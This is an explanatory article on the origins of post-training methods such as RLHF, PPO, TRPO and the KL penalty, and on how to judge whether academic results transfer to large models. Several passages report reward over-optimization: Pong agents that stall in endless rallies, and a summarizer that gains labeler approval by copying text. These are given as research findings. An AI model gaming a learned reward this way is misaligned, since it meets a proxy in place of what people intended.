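# Where Widely Used Post-Training Methods Came From: Universities, Companies and the Question of Transfer

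## Post-training and the meaning of a method's origin

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. It turns a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions or a reasoner that works through mathematics problems. Researchers at universities, companies and non-profit institutes have all helped develop its methods.

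Those methods also serve as evidence in a dispute about universities. Academic groups can rarely pay for the largest training runs, so they test their ideas on smaller models. This leaves open whether the results transfer, meaning whether a method keeps its advantage on a much larger model or training run. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis on post-training, lists this among its limitations. Its experiments stopped at models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its findings would need checking at 70 billion to a trillion. Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, describes students coming to him in despair after colleagues in industry told them, in effect, that academic work is irrelevant. He concedes that methods often fail when someone reimplements them in a new setting.

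One common reply is to name academic methods that became widely used. In *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, Ng (2024) asked whether universities can still do cutting-edge work on language models and answered "obviously yes". Ng gave as an example direct preference optimization (DPO), a simplified way of training on human preferences that came mainly from Stanford.

DPO is a fair example of a university result that transferred. People often call other post-training methods academic too, but several of the best known came from companies. OpenAI produced the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and also process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution. Anthropic produced Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek devised group relative policy optimization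 (GRPO), which judges each response against others to the same prompt. If a company devised a method and tested it on its own large models, the method's success is not evidence that university results transfer. But some of these methods build on university work, so attributing a method to a company requires as much care as attributing it to academia.

### One prompt, from pretraining to assistant

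Given a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Repeating this prediction produces a whole response. Pretraining trains the model to make these predictions on web pages, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The resulting model is very good at continuing text but not necessarily useful.

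*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's January announcement of its InstructGPT models, gives an example of the difference post-training makes. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the underlying pretrained model, replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's published reply was that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see them. GPT-3 may have replied as it did because, on a web page, a line like that prompt might well be one item in a list of exercises, and the most likely continuation is another item. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

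*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the three steps between the two replies. Later recipes have added and dropped stages, but their vocabulary still comes largely from this sequence.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training by imitation. A labeler, one of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired, reads a prompt such as the moon-landing request and writes a good answer. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. From here on, the model in training is usually called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

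Imitation alone is limited because someone has to write every answer, and a written answer doesn't show which of two decent alternatives is better. People find it much easier to compare answers than to write down a formula for a good one, so the next step uses comparisons. Suppose the policy produces two replies about the moon landing for a six-year-old. In Lambert's version of the example, one reply describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people building a special rocket and two astronauts walking around and coming home safely. The second reply is better for a six-year-old. The prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together make a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected pairs in bulk by asking labelers to rank four to nine replies at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

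A second model, the reward model, is then fitted to these choices. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winning reply, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two replies score the same, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first is one half. If the rocket reply scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices which labelers in fact made come out as probable. Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary.

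The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. No human reads the responses at this stage. OpenAI used roughly 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and the reward model scored the responses in place of the labelers. A team can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to them.

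### The objective

What the reinforcement learning step maximizes fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts drawn from $D$. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy, usually as it stood after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. For a given prompt, it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the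 two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a log ratio of about 2.3, so its score is reduced by 0.23.

The objective penalizes movement away from the SFT model because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group about 70% of the time, which is respectable given that the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but well short of perfect. A policy trained to maximize such a score will eventually produce responses that the reward model overrates and people would not like,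 which researchers call over-optimization. These responses tend to be far from anything in the comparison data, so a penalty on distance discourages them. With $\beta$ at zero, nothing in the objective limits how far the policy moves, and with $\beta$ very large, it hardly moves from the SFT model. The limit inside PPO restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, whereas the KL term refers to one fixed model throughout training.

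Many later methods change some part of this expression. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code replaces the learned $r$.

### Four events that people call the origin

A method's origin can refer to at least four events, which can be years apart and happen at different institutions: the idea, the working algorithm, the first convincing use on a language model, and adoption. A working algorithm is a procedure definite enough for others to run, with some evidence that it works. Adoption means documented use in training a released model.

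The idea behind RLHF, its first convincing use on language models and its adoption in a product came years apart. Lambert's timeline begins in 2008 with TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned a reward from the scores. Ouyang and colleagues credit a 2017 algorithm, which Paul Christiano and co-authors used to train simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons. Lambert dates the first RLHF on language models to 2019. Whether those early experiments were convincing is a matter of judgement, and a reader who finds them too narrow could defend a later date. Adoption came in January 2022, when OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the paid interface through which customers use its models. In the announcement, OpenAI called RLHF both "an existing technique" and a method it had "helped pioneer".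 Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different events.

Adoption is hard to date. The InstructGPT line had been on OpenAI's API in a trial form for more than a year by then, but the January 2021 version was trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. According to a footnote to the announcement, the models then on the API used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one in the paper. So even in a well-documented case, the published and adopted methods were not identical. Similarly, according to the slides of the RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, applying DPO research to Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, meant dealing with details of the data that nobody had studied, including training examples that gave the assistant's name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

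According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 project named RLVR in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular the following year. Neither fact shows who first rewarded a language model for answers that a program could check.

Adoption also doesn't measure a method's worth. Raffel objects to the premise that academic research should serve industry, and some of his group's work aimed to help decentralized communities build models without large companies. His objection is a good one against treating adoption as the purpose of research, but it is weaker against using adoption as evidence about transfer, meaning only whether a method still worked in a bigger setting.

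### Three rules for classifying a paper

Even after choosing which event marks a method's origin, one has to decide whether the paper behind it counts as academic. People use three different rules for this and rarely say which one.

The byline rule counts a paper as academic if any author gives a university affiliation. It is easy to apply but very generous, since one professor among thirty company engineers is enough. Large surveys need an equally mechanical rule, though it may depend on a particular author. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which compares the senior authors' institutions, attributes 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 industrial ones, making about three-quarters of the papers academic. *Training Language Models in Academia*, an invited talk that year at ICLR, a leading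 machine-learning conference, described the training of large language models as "almost entirely led by industry". Both can be true because most papers about such models do not involve training a large one.

The employer rule assigns a method to the institution where its lead author mainly worked while doing the research. This is closer to what people usually mean by "a Stanford method" or "an OpenAI method". The rule specifies the time of the research because researchers move. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, two of its authors had left OpenAI, one for Anthropic and the other for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The rule also requires a lead author, and that paper marks nine people as primary authors. All nine did the work at OpenAI, so choosing any of them gives the same result, but in a team from both universities and companies the choice could change the result.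 The rule also doesn't account for where researchers trained. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure of 70% of new doctorate holders going directly into industry, so university-trained people do much of the research at companies.

The resource rule identifies a method's origin by who supplied the staff time, models, data and compute (the processing power for training and experiments). OpenAI supplied all of these for InstructGPT, including its own staff, GPT-3, prompts from its customers and paid contractors. Other papers drew on several sources. The acknowledgments of *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, list a foundation grant, computing from MIT and research credits from OpenAI. A short list of contributions describes such cases more accurately than a one-word answer.

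The pretrained model complicates this rule. OpenAI said that its post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. That share has since grown in many recipes, but a university group that fine-tunes a company's openly released model still relies on a very large investment it did not make. It seems best to record the base model separately from the cost of the experiments, because otherwise hardly any recent academic work on post-training would count as academic.

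The three rules can classify the same paper differently, even in ordinary circumstances. If a doctoral student spends a summer at a company, tests an idea on its unreleased model and cluster, and publishes with her supervisor, the paper is academic by the byline and employer rules but mostly the company's by the resource rule. The resource rule is the most relevant to the claim that academic results transfer, because the doubt was always about experiments done with university resources. It is still an imperfect guide, since a company team may test a method on a small model and a university team with donated compute may use a large one, so the size of the test needs to be recorded separately.

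Some organizations are neither universities nor companies. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a non-profit research body that trains and releases whole models, including the Tülu and Olmo families. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, at 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours. Counting Ai2 as a university would make academia look able to run experiments that few departments could pay for, while counting it as a company would credit industry with work done outside any firm and published in full. Independent institutes therefore need their own category. The survey of senior authors also had 239 papers that were neither academic nor industrial, from hospitals, unaffiliated researchers and other bodies. Even the DPO paper lists a non-profit, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Network, alongside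 Stanford. An organization's category can also change over time. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory when its researchers published PPO in 2017, and it set up its profit-making arm only in 2019.

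## University reinforcement learning, PPO and learning from preferences, 1952–2017

University researchers had worked for decades on the problems behind InstructGPT's reward model and reinforcement learning step. Statisticians had a model of paired comparisons by 1952, and the basic rule for training a neural network by reward had been published by 1992. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built on both lines of work.

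### Scores from comparisons

Tasters who compare jams two at a time produce a list of wins and losses, from which an experimenter may want one score per jam. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what became the standard model for this. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\tau_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\tau_i}{\tau_i + \tau_j} = \sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j), \qquad \lambda_i = \log \tau_i .$$

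A jam of strength 3 therefore beats a jam of strength 1 three times in four. Ouyang and colleagues used the right-hand form for their reward model, with the reward $r(x,y)$ in place of $\lambda$. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single number, so it cannot represent tasters who reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *Paired Comparisons*, a later survey, Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications. The idea was older than his paper with Terry. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* cites Zermelo's 1929 work on the same ranking problem. Others have since reached the formula from many different starting points, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews. Every RLHF reward model of the InstructGPT type relies on this formula, which came from statistics rather than from an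 AI laboratory.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone built at the University of Texas at Austin, learns from praise and blame instead of comparisons. The trainer signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent fits a model that predicts this signal from the situation and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. After each signal, it corrects the model using the difference between the actual and predicted signals. If the trainer gives no signal, the agent leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

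Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explained why this is easier than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from a game score has to work out which of its earlier moves deserve credit. A human trainer has already thought about the long-term effects of a move, so the agent can treat the approval as a direct label on what it has just done, which reduces learning to ordinary prediction. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, ran the first test on the game Tetris. The agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, and they reported that this was ten times faster than the best agents learning without a person.

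Around 2011 several groups replaced the trainer's grades with comparisons. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argued that numerical rewards in many real-world domains are either unavailable or arbitrary, chosen to suit the algorithm. In medical treatment, for example, it is hard to defend any particular number as the penalty for a patient's death. Their framework needs only a partial ordering, so it allows for outcomes that nobody can rank against each other.

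Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, working in French public research, described a loop similar to InstructGPT's in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). A robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against others. The system learns from the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, the robot uses the estimate to build new candidates, and the cycle repeats. They tested it on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), added active learning, in which the system chooses what to ask the expert. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University also used active learning to limit the number of queries in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their method showed the expert short runs of two policies from the same starting point.

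These experiments were small. Christiano, Leike and colleagues later noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the French group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and that its reward estimates relied on hand-coded features. Wilson and his co-authors had used answers simulated by their own statistical model in place of human ones. In 2012 it was reasonable to doubt that the approach would work on a hard problem with real people.

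### The policy gradient and its baseline

RLHF also needs a way to improve a policy from reward alone. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the result, but a person's approval or a game's score has no formula to differentiate. Policy gradient methods differentiate the policy's action probabilities instead.

Suppose a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and then receives the reward $r(y)$. Its expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is

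$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta(y)$, and the last uses $\nabla \pi / \pi = \nabla \log \pi$. The result is an average over the policy's own outputs, so an algorithm can estimate it from samples without differentiating the reward. The algorithm samples some outputs, observes their rewards and makes each output more probable in proportion to its reward.

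Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, written at Northeastern University, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of algorithms of this kind. In the present notation, each one changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. The baseline does not disturb this as long as it does not depend on the sampled output, because its average contribution is $b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

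The baseline reduces noise. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between A, with a reward of 10, and B, with a reward of 9, and currently picks each half the time. If the parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, then $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of $+5$ and sampling B gives $-4.5$. These average to $+0.25$, the correct value, but each sample is far from it, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 9.5, sampling A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$ and sampling B gives $-0.5 \times -0.5 = +0.25$, so every sample gives the correct value. In real problems some noise remains, but a baseline near the average reward helps for the same reason. Later papers use the term advantage, written $A$, for an action's reward minus the policy's expected reward, and they usually train a second network, the value function,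 to estimate that expected reward.

Williams also covered episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end. The algorithm adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities over all the steps and multiplies the sum by the reward minus the baseline. A language model's response is an episode of this kind if each token counts as a step and the reward model scores the finished text.

This work was done mostly, but not entirely, at universities. Williams traced one way of setting the baseline, a running estimate of the reward, to Richard Sutton's 1984 work. By the time Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) published a joint conference paper, Sutton was at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. His co-authors were at universities.

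### TRPO limits the size of an update

The policy gradient shows which way to change a policy but not how far, because it describes only the effect of a very small change. Too large a change can make the policy worse, and the worse policy then collects worse data for the next update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm, TRPO, to address this problem. All five authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and American defence research agencies funded part of the work.

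TRPO starts from the probability ratio between the new policy and the old policy that collected the data,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$. If the new policy would take an action 1.5 times as often as the old one did, that action's advantage should count 1.5 times. TRPO therefore solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta .$$

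The constraint defines the trust region, within which the old data are still a reasonable guide to the new policy. This constraint is separate from RLHF's KL penalty.

It was based on a theorem that extended a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford. By this theorem, the new policy's true performance is at least the estimate from old data minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any situation. An algorithm that always maximizes this lower bound can never make the policy worse. But $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, so the policy would hardly change. The Berkeley group therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit and used the average divergence instead of the largest. They acknowledged that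 the practical algorithm departs from the theorem and supported it with experiments.

TRPO, with $\delta$ at 0.01, found the best solutions on simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient, an older method with a fixed penalty, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The two versions of TRPO scored 10.8 and 34.2 on *Breakout*, where DeepMind's deep Q-learning had scored 168, but both narrowly beat it on *Pong*. Each game had only one run, so small differences mean little. TRPO's appeal was that the same method could handle both robots and games. The Atari network had 33,500 parameters, and training took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer, which a university laboratory could easily afford.

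### PPO replaces the constraint with a clipped ratio

By 2017 John Schulman, TRPO's lead author, had moved from Berkeley to OpenAI, where he and four colleagues simplified it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, objected that TRPO was relatively complicated. It also did not work with some common network designs, such as those in which the policy and the value function share parameters. Solving a constrained problem at each update takes special machinery, and they wanted something that ordinary gradient steps could optimize. PPO drops the constraint and maximizes

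$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the clip range, typically 0.2, and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's theorem. At 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged and sets any ratio outside that range to the nearer limit.

Suppose an action turned out better than expected, with an advantage of $+1$. The old policy gave it a probability of 0.2. After several gradient steps on the same batch, the new policy gives it 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, the clipped term is $1.2 \times 1 = 1.2$, and PPO takes the smaller, 1.2. Raising the probability further would still give 1.2, so this sample no longer pushes the policy in that direction.

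The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Term used | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |

If a bad action has become more likely, clipping alone would remove the gradient that corrects the mistake. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped objectives restores it. A ratio can still leave the clipping range, because updates for other samples can push it outside. PPO only removes the incentive to move the ratio further, which is a weaker restriction than TRPO's constraint, and it came with no equivalent of the Berkeley theorem.

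The evidence for PPO was again experimental. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best KL penalty, whose strength adjusted itself during training, averaged 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. These results clearly support some kind of limit, but the case for clipping in particular is weaker, since a clip range of 0.3 scored only 0.70. Of three algorithms tested on 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games. On reward at the end of training, ACER won 28 games and PPO 19. PPO learned quickly and was much simpler than ACER, requiring changes to only a few lines of a standard policy gradient program.

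OpenAI did not need a large company's resources for the main comparison of PPO with other methods. The researchers chose robotics tasks that required little computation, and the policy network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. All three rules for classifying a paper attribute PPO to OpenAI, but the original tests were about the same size as Berkeley's. PPO's later success on language models is therefore an example of a method that was tested in small experiments and then worked at a larger scale, regardless of which institution ran the experiments.

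### Human preferences and deep reinforcement learning

A month before the PPO paper, Christiano and colleagues published the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues later credited. Of the six authors, two listed OpenAI as their affiliation, three listed DeepMind, and one listed none. They wanted to train an agent on tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write down a reward for it.

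Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a simulated world, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a separate network predicts. In the second, a person sees pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge. The third refits the reward network to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total predicted reward as its score. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, the model treats 10% of answers as random, which limits its confidence in any choice to 95%.

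The reward network consisted of several networks, each fitted to a different sample of the choices, and the system prioritized questions about pairs on which they disagreed. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

In most tests, the researchers used standard benchmarks but hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to measure success. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

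On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than answers that a program generated from the real reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them and beat the standard method on the driving game *Enduro*, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. It never got past the first level of *Qbert*. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so the comparison between human and programmed answers is rough.

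The researchers also trained behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result doesn't show that an untrained person could have taught the robot as quickly.

Another experiment is directly relevant to later language models. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy drifted into situations that the reward network had never seen. On *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This was over-optimization of a learned reward, several years before InstructGPT. The remedy was to keep asking people about the agent's current behaviour.

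### What the companies took over and what they added

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as that of Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of collecting feedback was close to that of Wilson and colleagues. They trained their robots with TRPO, which came from Berkeley, and their Atari agents with A2C, a version of an algorithm from a 2016 paper. They did not use PPO. They claimed scale as their own contribution. By replacing hand-coded features with neural networks, and whole demonstrations with short clips, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in France while using less than ten times as much human time.

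They estimated that one Atari run cost only about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. A university could have paid that, although the figure excludes researchers' salaries and failed runs. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which included university researchers, extended Knox and Stone's method to deep networks. Its authors came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin. These papers offer little evidence that learning from human feedback needed a company's budget.

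Companies employed people who had developed the university methods. Schulman is the clearest example, since he led the work on TRPO at Berkeley and then on its replacement, PPO, at OpenAI. PPO should be credited to OpenAI, which employed him and his co-authors when they devised the clipped objective. But its use of the probability ratio, its concern about step size and its comparison with TRPO all drew on his Berkeley work. A footnote on one of the baseline methods in the PPO paper also points to code in the homework repository of a Berkeley course on deep reinforcement learning.

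None of this work involved a language model. The networks that learned to hop and play *Pong* were so small that TRPO's reuse in the preference experiments is weak evidence about transfer to larger ones. Company laboratories began testing that transfer in 2019, when they applied PPO and learned rewards to text.

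## Company laboratories apply human feedback to language models, 2019–2023

In 2019 it was unclear whether the method of Christiano and colleagues would work for language, because judging a summary means also reading the original text, while judging a clip of a hopping robot takes a few seconds. Over the next three years OpenAI applied the method to passages of fiction, then to summaries, and then to prompts from its customers. Anthropic had a model supply part of the feedback, and DeepMind asked people to mark the individual steps of a solution.

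### First experiments with GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), whose eight authors all worked at OpenAI, used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the company's language model of that year. In the simpler experiments, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labelers picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and PPO used its scores to train the language model. After training with 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

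Summarization was harder, and the model mostly learned to copy. The researchers collected 60,000 choices from labelers for each of two sources, news articles and posts on the discussion site Reddit. Of the sentences in the model's summaries, 71% for Reddit and 98% for news were copied whole from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but the first three sentences of the text did slightly better with the same labelers.

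Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labelers may also have looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. On the Reddit task, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46%. So the policy was doing well by the labelers' standard, which was not the one the researchers intended.

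A university group, Böhm, Gao and colleagues, was working on the same problem. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), they learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. The German Research Foundation supported the work. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE, a standard score that counts words shared with a reference summary. Ziegler and colleagues called this concurrent work and wrote that it studied the learned reward in more detail, while their own work covered a wider range of tasks at a larger computational scale. Neither group was alone in bringing learned human rewards to text in 2019, and earlier researchers had used human ratings as rewards in translation and dialogue.

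### A penalty first tested on melodies

Ziegler and colleagues also added the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The researchers credited the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, worked with a network that composed melodies one note at a time. A network trained only to predict the next note tends to wander and to repeat itself. They rewarded theirs for following rules of music theory, while a frozen copy of the original network supplied the probabilities it had learned from real tunes. The new policy $q$ maximized

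$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the frozen network and $c$ a constant. Multiplying by $c$ gives $\mathbb{E}_q[r] - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is the RLHF objective with $c$ in place of $\beta$. Listeners found the melodies more pleasing than the original network's, and the same approach produced a higher share of valid molecules when the network wrote chemical formulas as strings. The idea of rewarding an agent while penalizing its distance from a prior policy came from control theory, and Jaques and her co-authors brought it to pretrained sequence models.

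Four of the six authors listed Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and three of those four also listed a university or a public research institute. The other two were at Cambridge. Jaques listed both Google Brain and MIT, so it would be misleading to call the paper either academic or industrial. The second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), lists only MIT in its byline. It applied the penalty to chatbots. Jaques and her colleagues based the reward on people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation, because they thought that asking people to press a button would not scale. OpenAI later paid people for explicit judgements and greatly expanded this approach, but it kept the penalty.

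This is a good example of transfer. Researchers tested the penalty on small recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind GPT-2, and OpenAI later used it on a model with 175 billion parameters. The penalty also has a convenient mathematical property. As Ziegler and colleagues noted, the best possible policy under the objective is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

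If $\beta = 0.5$ and one response scores one point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its probability relative to the other's by $e^2$, or about 7.4. DPO starts from the formula for this optimal policy.

### Better labels and larger models

OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, but they put much of their effort into the labelers. In the earlier system, labeling and training ran at the same time, so some of a poor labeler's choices were already in the reward model by the time anyone noticed. The new team sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches. They paid by the hour, trained every labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the worst performers.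 On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it was trained only on Reddit posts.

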